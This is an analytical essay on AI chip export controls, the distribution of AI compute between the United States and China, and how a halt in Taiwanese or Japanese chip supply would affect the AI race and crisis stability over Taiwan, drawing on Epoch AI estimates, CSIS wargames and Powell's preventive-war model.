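Supporters of the controls point out that the restrictions cover the supplies that take longest to replace. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and, even by optimistic estimates, will not make chips with its own machines before 2028. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. Supporters see smuggling and stockpiling as reasons to enforce the controls faster and more strictly.

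Opponents argue that every cut-off gives the target a reason to pay for a substitute. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and James describes domestic chips taking over that market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes the same argument about chipmaking machines. Both companies have an interest in this argument because the controls reduce their sales, but the mechanism is plausible. Chinese fabs once preferred foreign tools because local ones ruined more wafers. When they could no longer count on getting foreign tools, they had to buy from local toolmakers, which gained orders and production experience that subsidies had not provided.

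A simple rule helps to separate the two claims. Let p be the chance, in any year, that a supplier's government cuts off an input, V the loss if it does, and c the yearly cost of developing a substitute. Building the substitute pays if

p × V > c

Suppose a cut-off would cost China $100 billion and developing substitutes costs $5 billion a year (invented figures). Developing them is then worthwhile once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 5 percent. A first ban might raise that chance from 1 percent to 50 percent and change the decision. A tenth ban can hardly raise it further, because Chinese planners already expect to be cut off. By this reasoning, tightening an existing ban on EUV machines or Blackwell chips does little to encourage Chinese substitutes, since China is already paying for them. New bans on things that Chinese fabs can still buy, such as older DUV machines and servicing,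 would encourage substitutes much more. Dassen's objection is therefore strongest against the parts of the MATCH Act that affect ASML most.

Selling the H200 to China may not keep the country dependent on Nvidia. The Trump administration argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers using American chips and software, but Beijing responded by restricting the imports. It had also been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, years before the main export controls, so American sales could slow that effort but probably not end it.

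How much an export control achieves depends on how long it takes to replace the restricted supply. Chinese restrictions on gallium will probably lose force within several years if other governments pay for recovery plants at existing refineries. EUV optics have gone uncopied for much longer. The choice of controls also matters, because a ban on accelerators without a ban on the tools to make them would give Chinese designers a protected home market and the means to supply it. The United States bans both, but Chinese fabs bought many of their tools before the ban.

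Even a lasting shortage of chips would not necessarily leave China equally far behind in AI, because its developers can train models more efficiently, rent chips abroad and learn from published work. The controls have clearly limited how many advanced chips China has, but their effect on the quality of its models is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what its developers would have built with unlimited access to chips.

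### Compute as a way to govern AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the concentration that makes export controls possible could also let governments supervise AI more generally. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large, power-hungry buildings, which outsiders can detect. Suppliers can withhold chips, but an algorithm or dataset is hard to take back once others have copied it. Officials can count chips and calculate their processing power. So few companies make the chips that a rule for a handful of firms covers almost all new supply.

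Sastry and colleagues propose three uses for these properties. Governments could gain visibility, for example through an international registry of AI chips. They could direct computing power towards projects they consider beneficial. They could enforce limits, for example by requiring several parties to approve the use of a large cluster. Export controls are one form of enforcement, but most of these ideas do not require one country to deny chips to another.

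Washington is already moving towards tracking exported chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits. This resembles the panopticon effect, with the chip's maker collecting the information.

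Sastry and colleagues warn that such measures could invade privacy, hold back useful research and concentrate power among those who control the chips. They recommend exempting hardware not meant for AI and small amounts of computing. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because better algorithms reduce how much a given capability needs, and a specialised model could be harmful without using much.

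Export controls can work against this kind of supervision by making some chips harder to count, since a company that smuggles GPUs has reason to hide them. If China completes its own supply chain, its accelerators will come from a few plants there, whose output inspectors could count as easily as TSMC's. But Washington would need Beijing's agreement to get that information, because it could no longer demand it through Nvidia or TSMC.

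## What a supply failure would do to the AI race

At the end of 2025 the United States held about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and during 2026 it added chips about sixteen times as fast. A supply failure would cut only the supply of new chips, so its effect on the race depends on whose deliveries stop and how much computing power each country already has.

### Compute by country and developer

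Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72 percent went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That gives China about 2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's research on smuggling implies the same total, since its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is about a third of China's compute. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's total could be 50 percent larger.

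Five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, including 2.96 million from Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, 2026 sales would be about 33 million, compared with 46 million at the faster growth rate of earlier years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply 23 million and Huawei 880,000.

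| Millions of H100 equivalents | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Added in 2026 | 24 | 1.5 | 33 |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 38 | 3.5 | 53 |

The American figure for 2026 is based on the assumption that the country's share of sales stayed at 72 percent. The Chinese figure is Huawei's output plus an assumed 0.6 million for other Chinese designers and smuggled chips.

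Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. Estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* range from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents, which is too wide to add to the table. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a US rule issued in November 2026 closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group expects the ratio of the American stock to everything Chinese firms can use, including rented chips, to be up to 7 to 1 in 2027 if Washington sells China access to its chips, and 12 to 1 if it enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling.

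The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
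| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million chips, a little under a third of all those sold. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. The ranking may have changed since, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How a halt changes the lead

Suppose a leader holds 5 units of compute and adds 5 a year, while a rival holds 1 and adds 1. If S is a country's stock and F its yearly additions, the lead after t years is

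lead = (S_leader + F_leader × t) / (S_rival + F_rival × t)

| What stops for two years | Leader's stock | Rival's stock | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 3 | 5 to 1 |
| Both countries' supply | 5 | 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Only the leader's supply | 5 | 3 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Only the rival's supply | 15 | 1 | 15 to 1 |

If only the leader's supply stops, its lead halves when the rival has doubled its stock. Doubling takes S_rival / F_rival years, which is one year in this example. China would need more than two years to double its stock at its 2026 rate, and longer if the same failure also cut some of its supply.

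Chips also wear out and become obsolete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because recent sales are much larger than older ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, finds that past generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. If every chip left service at that age, the world would lose only about 6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028, or 11 percent of its 2026 stock. It would lose another 14 million in 2029 and 33 million in 2030. Most of the stock would therefore still be usable after a two-year halt, but very little would be fit for frontier training after four years. Older chips could still do less demanding work.

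American data centres would keep growing for about half a year after the last logic wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finishes the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships. At the 2026 rate, about 7 million H100 equivalents bound for the United States are past that stage at any time. Installing them takes further weeks or months.

### Three failures compared

The scenarios in this table start on 1 January 2027 and run to the end of 2028. Without a failure, each country is assumed to keep adding chips at its 2026 rate. Accounting for retired chips would lower every American total by about 4 million and every Chinese total by about 0.6 million.

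| Failure | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 6.5 | 13 to 1 |
| EUV deliveries stop | 81 | 6.5 | 13 to 1 |
| Taiwan's fabs stop, but its packaging lines keep working | 56 | 5.5 | 10 to 1 |
| Taiwan's fabs and packaging lines stop | 46 | 5.5 | 8 to 1 |
| Nittobo's glass cloth plant in Fukushima is lost | 61 | 4.9 | 12 to 1 |

**EUV deliveries.** A halt throughout 2027 would leave the world with 19 percent fewer EUV machines than planned, and in the table, American additions in 2028 fall by the same share. The true loss would probably be smaller, since accelerator designers could outbid other buyers for wafers. By the end of 2028 the shortfall in machines would reach about 35 percent, and chip output would fall most in 2029 and after. China has no EUV machines and would lose nothing directly. But if deliveries stopped because Zeiss SMT could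 no longer make optics, Chinese fabs would also stop getting new DUV machines from ASML.

American supply would fall much sooner if ASML's engineers and spare parts disappeared too. EUV machines without service might lose half their output within a year, by the earlier estimate of wear. The loss from a destroyed Zeiss plant would last for years.

If Taiwan's chip fabs stopped, the United States would lose far more new compute than China. In January 2026, 94 percent of US GPU imports came from Taiwan, according to the consultancy Chmura. If the packaging lines survived, TSMC's Phoenix fab could supply up to about a third of the logic that accelerator designers used in 2026, provided they outbid everyone else; the table uses a quarter. If packaging stopped too, only the accelerators already finished, about seven weeks' worth, would ship at first. For the period after that, the table uses a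 tenth of normal additions, supplied by plants elsewhere.

China would lose its supply of smuggled Nvidia chips, but Huawei could keep making processors at SMIC. About 500,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Huawei is making in 2026 use Chinese memory. The rest depend mostly on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. The table uses a generous estimate of 1 million H100 equivalents a year for all Chinese designers combined. Chinese regulators are also considering a ban on local firms using foreign foundries for advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Such a ban would make China's AI industry less dependent on Taiwan.

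Even so, the United States would keep a large lead for years. If Chinese output doubled every year from 1 million in 2027, China would not match the frozen American stock until 2032. If chips were retired after four years, China would catch up around 2030, because nearly all of today's American chips would be gone. That would require Taiwan's supply to be lost for four years, with Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs replacing little of it.

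Forecasts of the recovery time differ widely. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a forecast that world processor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Based on the steps needed to move a chip to another foundry, it would probably take two to four years to produce the first large accelerators and longer to return to the former volume.

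A supply failure could hurt China's wider economy more than America's. Epoch AI used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China also exports hardware for American data centres. *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics analysis that a slower American build-out could do China more economic harm than strategic good. That analysis concerned US politics, but a halt in accelerator deliveries would also slow construction.

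**A shared material.** Losing Nittobo's Fukushima plant would cut both countries' supply if Chinese accelerators depend on its cloth as much as American ones do. The table assumes, as before, a 60 percent loss that begins after 13 weeks and lasts until a new plant opens two years after the disaster. The shortage slows the growth of the American lead, which ends up slightly smaller than it would without a failure. In absolute terms, the United States would lose about 25 million H100 equivalents and China about 1.6 million.

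A shortage of a material rarely affects the United States and China equally. If glass cloth ran short, Nvidia could outbid Huawei for the remaining supply, and the Japanese government could decide who received it. But China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*), so a shortage caused by Beijing would spare Chinese fabs.

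### Owners, renters and users of a frozen stock

Within the United States, a halt would favour companies that already own chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100 equivalents. Google DeepMind used roughly 1.6 million, so Google could triple DeepMind's compute by taking capacity from its cloud customers and other products, without buying more chips.

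OpenAI and Anthropic are more vulnerable because they rent nearly all their compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Some of the companies they rent from also compete with them, including Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, and Microsoft, which has its own AI division. Existing contracts would protect both developers for a time, but they would have to renew those contracts when hardly any new chips were available. A start-up without a contract would be worse off. It could buy used chips or pay whatever cloud companies asked, but it would struggle to assemble a large cluster at any price.

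The leading developers could keep growing for a while by taking compute from other users. If the five in the table had taken over all the compute outside China at the end of 2025, they would have had almost three times as much as they did. OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year, and at that pace the five would have used up the extra capacity in about nine months. They would never get all of it, because banks, advertisers, universities and governments also need chips. Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a larger share of world compute over the next few years, which would tie their growth more closely to total chip production. A halt in 2027 or 2028 would therefore hurt them sooner than one in 2025 would have.

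Developers would also have to choose between training new models and serving existing ones. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users, or roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents each. If users' needs grew by half and the total stayed fixed, the compute left for research and training would fall by half. OpenAI could avoid some of this by raising prices, limiting free use or making its models run on less compute. Research now takes serving capacity too, because researchers use coding agents, AI programs that write and test software. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of these agents was recently doubling about every month.

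### How far better algorithms could carry progress

A developer with a fixed number of chips can still improve its models by using them better. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, according to *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki on AI. Halving every eight months makes each chip worth 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as much after a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year over the same recent period, so algorithms would have supplied this share of its combined growth:

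ln 2.8 / (ln 2.8 + ln 4) ≈ 43 percent

Taking logarithms converts the two yearly multipliers into amounts that can be added. The range of 5 to 14 months gives shares from 55 percent down to 30 percent. The calculation is rough because the eight-month estimate is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, and OpenAI's compute includes chips that serve users.

If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a developer with frozen compute would therefore advance at a little under half its previous speed. There are two reasons to expect slower progress. First, finding better algorithms takes experiments, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Second, some algorithmic gains appear only with more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested innovations on small models and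 searched the literature for others. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement out of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They attributed most of the remainder to the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute.

A chip shortage would give researchers more reason to look for ways to use less compute. A developer whose compute doubles twice a year has 16 times as much after two years, so waiting for new chips is more attractive than spending those two years finding a tenfold saving. If deliveries stopped, the same saving would be very valuable. Coding agents could also make each experiment easier to set up, though they would use some of the same chips. I would guess that a year without new deliveries would slow progress at the leading developers by more than half but not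 stop it.

### Slower race or sharper one

Some writers expect a halt in chip supply to delay advanced AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over the island would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to compute. It adds that if the United States and China sabotaged each other badly enough, they could significantly delay artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Researchers could use such a delay to study how to control advanced models. But safety researchers need chips too, and a developer that could not buy more might cut their share before cutting the share that serves paying customers.

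A delay would also help more if it affected both the United States and China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes the case that Anthropic and others make for limiting the speed of frontier development. In that view, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Losing a material that both countries depend on would come closest to meeting this condition, because it would leave the American lead almost unchanged. Losing Taiwan would slow the United States more, and American developers might then resist any further limits.

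The opposite fear is that scarce chips would make the race more dangerous. A reader's comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that if the United States lost its supply from Taiwan, China could end up with about as much compute. Neither country's leading developer would then have a lead that gave it time to fix a model that turned out to have harmful goals. The estimates above make equal compute between the countries unlikely for several years, but single projects could reach it more easily because the American stock is divided among many companies. China's 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 slightly exceeded what OpenAI used. If Beijing pooled China's chips in one project while American companies kept competing for theirs, the leading projects could be much closer in compute than the countries.

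Governments might also treat installed chips as a military asset. According to the essay on Taiwan war timelines, leaders who came to see AI as decisive during a war might attack fabs and data centres and run secret programmes, leaving little room for safety research or cooperation. The danger would be greater if they believed that AI was about to build its own successors without human help. Goujon and Reynolds write that the main dispute is whether reaching that point would give the front-runner a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the advantage were decisive, a country with enough installed chips might hurry to reach that point before its rival's supply recovered. If the effects were gradual, a year or two without deliveries would matter less, and governments would have less reason to take risks.

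An accident that disrupted chip supplies to both countries, such as an earthquake in Japan, would therefore be more likely than a war over Taiwan to slow the race without intensifying it. In either case, the slowdown would be temporary. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the halt, and developers could apply them all to the new chips at once when deliveries resumed. Capabilities might then rise faster than before the halt, so any safety work that needed the extra time would have to be finished before the new chips arrived.

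## Taiwan's fabs and crisis stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when tension rises. A war that stopped Taiwan's fabs would cut off far more new computing power for the United States than for China, and Beijing might see that difference as an advantage. China claims Taiwan, which has its own elected government, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for the island, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry makes the island safer, while some American analysts fear that it now gives Beijing a reason to attack.

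### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. He based the argument on Taiwan's dominance in making computer hardware, according to *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026). According to ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, the theory is that China may hold back because a war would interrupt chip imports it needs, and that the United States is more likely to intervene because it needs the same chips.

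China depends heavily on Taiwanese chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* puts Taiwan's share of China's chip imports at up to 60 percent, and Asia Times estimates that Taiwan supplies about a third of China's chips. Chinese factories build many of them into phones and computers for export. But American export controls already keep Nvidia's best accelerators out of China, so a war would cut off little of the AI hardware China can now get. Taiwan's ordinary chips therefore do more than its frontier chips to deter a Chinese attack.

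China would suffer enormous losses in a war even if Taiwan made no chips. Taiwan News argues that sanctions would idle much of Chinese manufacturing whether or not the goods contained semiconductors. The deterrent effect of Taiwan's fabs therefore depends on how much losing the chips would add to those losses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* accepts that chips make using force more damaging for China, but expects China to attack almost regardless of the losses if Taiwan formally declared independence.

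The evidence that Taiwan's chips make the United States more likely to defend it is mixed. Taipei Times (2025) calls the "silicon shield" a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of Taiwan since 1945 and Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and President Clinton sent two carrier groups to the area in the 1990s. These cases show that Washington can act without a chip motive, but they don't settle whether chips would change its decision now, when China's armed forces are much stronger and intervention would risk far greater losses. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) predicts that closer cooperation on AI chips will deepen the American interest in Taiwan's security.

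Dependence on Taiwan's fabs could also make Washington more cautious. Fighting near Tainan could wreck the fabs that American troops had come to protect, so a president might prefer a quick settlement that preserved the supply of chips.

The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* (2024) raises another possibility, that China may want the fabs for itself. Captured fabs would be of little use because they need ASML's engineers, Japanese photoresist and American tools, all of which the governments concerned would cut off. Asia Times suggests a more plausible motive, denying the chips to the United States, which China could do without running any of the fabs.

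### What a blockade or war would cost

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2022 that a blockade stopping Taiwan's trade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. It estimated that companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. Its estimates exclude the effects of sanctions and any military response.

Bloomberg Economics used economic models in January 2024 to estimate how much output each country would lose in the first year.

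| | Blockade that cuts Taiwan off from world trade | War that draws in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5% | 10% (about $10 trillion) |
| Taiwan | 12% | 40% |
| China | 9% | 17% |
| United States | 3% | 7% |

The war scenario combines the loss of Taiwan's advanced chips with disrupted shipping, a near-halt in trade between China and the American side, and a financial shock. In both scenarios, China loses more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States does. This supports the idea that economic costs deter Beijing, though much of the Chinese loss comes from broken trade and would occur even without a chip shortage.

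Both estimates are probably too low for the United States today. Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly tripled between January 2024 and January 2026, and much American investment now goes into data centres that need its chips. If the fabs are damaged, a one-year estimate also misses later losses, because moving production to another foundry would take more than a year.

### Coercion short of invasion

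China has options less drastic than invasion. In a blockade, its armed forces would stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan. In a quarantine, which CSIS described in 2024, the Chinese coast guard would inspect or turn back selected ships and call it law enforcement. The United States would then have to decide whether these actions against merchant ships justified going to war.

In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS wargamed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the landing in most of the games but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Taiwan lost when it fought alone. In *Lights Out?* (2025), CSIS wargamed a blockade 26 times and found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Natural gas ran out in about ten days. If no fuel got through, electricity eventually fell to about a fifth of normal, too little for any manufacturing.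 Convoys could bring in supplies, but with heavy losses of ships and lives, and some players escalated to a wider war. CSIS concluded that a blockade would not be an easy or safe choice for Beijing.

Wargames like these show which decisions matter and where supplies fail. They provide little evidence about how likely a blockade is, because the designers choose the rules and American players can only guess how Chinese leaders think.

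China's armed forces have repeatedly rehearsed parts of a blockade of Taiwan. They closed off areas around the island and fired missiles over it in August 2022, after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. In October 2024 they practised blockading ports while coast guard ships circled Taiwan. In April 2025 they simulated strikes on ports and energy sites. At the end of December 2025 they again practised closing the main ports, in a two-day live-fire exercise that disrupted travel for more than 100,000 air passengers. ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* also describes invasion drills at a replica of Taiwan's presidential palace.

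These drills make a real blockade harder to recognise, because for a day or two it would look like another exercise. They also suggest that Beijing wants to be able to apply pressure in small doses, though none of them proves that it intends to attack.

Limited interruptions would affect the supply of accelerators slowly. Finished chips leave Taiwan by air, so a quarantine of the ports would first reduce imports of fuel and chemicals. Nvidia's stock of finished goods could cover a two-week interruption, but a power cut could ruin wafers that take months to replace. Repeated interruptions would also push buyers to order elsewhere, and each one would reduce China's leverage.

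### "Broken nest"

Deterrence can work by denial, which persuades an attacker that the attack will fail, or by punishment, which persuades the attacker that the consequences will outweigh the gains even if it succeeds. McKinney and Harris (2021) argue in *Broken Nest* that denial is losing credibility in the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese analyst told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

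"Broken Nest" proposes making Taiwan "unwantable" to China. Taiwan would buy weapons suited to repelling a landing and prepare its citizens for a long resistance. The United States would organise sanctions and signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons after an invasion. The paper's best-known proposal is a threat to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades.

McKinney and Harris acknowledge that the threat is hard to make credible. Taiwan's leaders would have to destroy the island's most valuable industry either while they might still win the war or after losing it, when doing so would only impoverish their own people. McKinney and Harris suggest committing in advance, through a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically and through public plans to evacuate skilled engineers. As a precedent, they cite Sweden's threat to wreck its iron ore mines if Nazi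 Germany invaded.

Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist, objected in a podcast debate (McKinney, Harris and Chan's *Broken Nest*, 2022) that President Xi Jinping accepts economic harm for political goals, citing the crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private tutoring. Chan thinks that China fears losing food and fuel more than chips, and that any Taiwanese politician who backed the plan would suffer badly for it. Harris replied that even an ideological leader can take losses into account, and pointed to press reports that Xi worries about access to Taiwanese chips. In his view, Taiwan's elites already use the industry to attract allies, and the plan would also use it to deter a Chinese invasion.

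Cliff (2022), in the second part of the *Broken Nest* podcast, agrees with Chan that losing chips would add little to China's losses in a war. China sold the United States and Japan more than $600 billion of goods a year, and a war would probably stop that trade anyway. He says Taiwan's value to Beijing is mostly symbolic, so outsiders cannot calculate how much loss would deter an attack. He would keep some of the punishments as a supplement but rely on the ability to stop an invasion, which he thinks the United States can maintain without an all-out arms race.

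The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would hurt Taiwan's defence, because its missiles need advanced chips, and favours a chip embargo on China instead. An embargo is easier to reverse, which makes it easier to threaten and leaves something to bargain over. It would only work if China did not control the fabs.

Before becoming the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby called destroying TSMC imperative if China tried to seize it and said the decision should not rest with Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan*. Moving the decision to Washington would make the threat to destroy the fabs more believable, since Americans would not be destroying their own industry. It would also give Taiwanese voters a reason to distrust their main protector.

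The proposal to deter a Chinese attack by threatening to destroy Taiwan's fabs looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2021. Export controls have reduced what China would lose if the fabs were destroyed, while the AI boom has increased what the United States would lose. If Beijing attacked mainly to cut off the supply of American AI chips, destroying the fabs would achieve that goal.

### The closing window

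A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now. Powell (2006) worked out when this reasoning leads to war even though both sides know all the facts. Because war destroys value, there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting, but a rising state cannot bind itself to honour that division once it is stronger.

Suppose two states share a stream of benefits worth 1 a year, and whoever wins a war takes all of it. Fighting permanently destroys a fraction c. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and later with probability p + Δ. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

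(1 − p) × (1 − c)

a year. If it waits, the rising state will later insist on at least what it could win by force, (p + Δ)(1 − c), so the declining state can keep at most

1 − (p + Δ) × (1 − c)

Anything it receives before the shift hardly matters to a state that plans far ahead. Comparing the two amounts gives Powell's condition. The declining state prefers to fight if

Δ × (1 − c) > c

The left side is the expected shift in power, measured by what force could win. The right side is the total cost of fighting.

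Let the United States be the rising state, with a 60 percent chance of winning today, and let war destroy 20 percent of what is at stake (invented figures). By fighting now, China can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If AI raises the American chance to 70 percent, China can keep up to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 by waiting, so peace is better. If the chance rises to 90 percent, waiting leaves at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and China does better by fighting now. The tipping point is a shift of 25 percentage points. It rises steeply with the cost of war:

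| Share of the stakes that war destroys | Shift in power needed for war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points, which is impossible |

If war permanently destroyed 17 percent, the share of output that Bloomberg Economics expects China to lose in one year, a shift of about 20 points would be enough to meet Powell's condition. A serious risk of nuclear war would make the cost too high for the condition to hold. Leaders who misjudged the cost could still start a war that Powell's formula rules out.

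The speed of the shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell's general version compares the change in power from one period to the next with the cost of war. If power moves a few points a year, the declining state can accept slightly worse terms each year and never be better off fighting.

### Could AI from Taiwanese chips shift power that far?

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, moving against Taiwan could slow US progress by cutting off its chips and also bring the island under Beijing's control. They would have reason to act before TSMC's foreign plants could replace the ones in Taiwan, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect before 2030. Several political dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered the armed forces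 to be able to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons for doubt. They think Taiwan is mainly a political question for Beijing and AI is at most an added incentive. China's economy is weak, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its armed forces. Its leaders may also think talk of human-level AI is overblown, since they seem more interested in applying AI to robots and industry.

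Whether AI could overturn the military balance is disputed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), warns that AI far beyond human ability could locate nuclear submarines or make missile defences nearly perfect, which would leave a rival unable to retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to describe the fear that the leading state might use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. By Powell's reasoning, a promise not to trample would reassure nobody unless the leading state had limited its own ability to break it before becoming dominant.

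The political scientist James Fearon, whose earlier work Powell built on, is less worried because he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Others think espionage would soon erase any lead. Specialists in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether such AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people.

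Rendall and colleagues doubt that fear of AI alone would start a war, because leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They draw on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible, rapid acceleration in a rival's AI could lead a government to take similar risks. Even if fear of AI alone would not start a war, an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in one.

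One close historical parallel is from the early 1960s, when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States accepted a real shift in power, though it remained far stronger than China.

Attacking Taiwan would also be a poor way to stop an American breakthrough, because chips already installed would keep running. By the earlier estimate, the United States would still have about eight times China's computing power after a two-year halt. An attack would come too late to stop a breakthrough that was months away, and if the breakthrough were ten years away, Beijing could wait and build its own chips. The incentive is strongest if Chinese leaders expect a breakthrough in perhaps two to five years and believe that it needs far more chips than the United States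 already has, but few outsiders know whether any of them think so.

### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of a rival's AI to produce a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. States would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to disable any such project before it succeeded. Rivals would have reason to act because a successful project could let one state dominate them, and a failed one could produce an AI that no one controls. Their threats would range from espionage and covert sabotage to open attack.

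Hendrycks and colleagues think that these conditions already exist, because large data centres are hard to hide or protect. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that governments make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

Concentrated chip supply gives states another possible target, and Hendrycks and colleagues include chip plants in their list of what saboteurs might interfere with. Threats against Taiwan's fabs would work very differently from threats against a single project:

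| | Threat to one AI project | Threat to Taiwan's fabs |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | The project | New chips for nearly every American developer |
| When it takes effect | At once | After months, while installed chips keep running |
| How long it lasts | Until the developer repairs the damage or moves to other chips | Two to four years or more |
| Who else loses | Other users of the data centre | Taiwan, and much of the world economy |
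| Who is exposed | Both superpowers | Mainly the United States |

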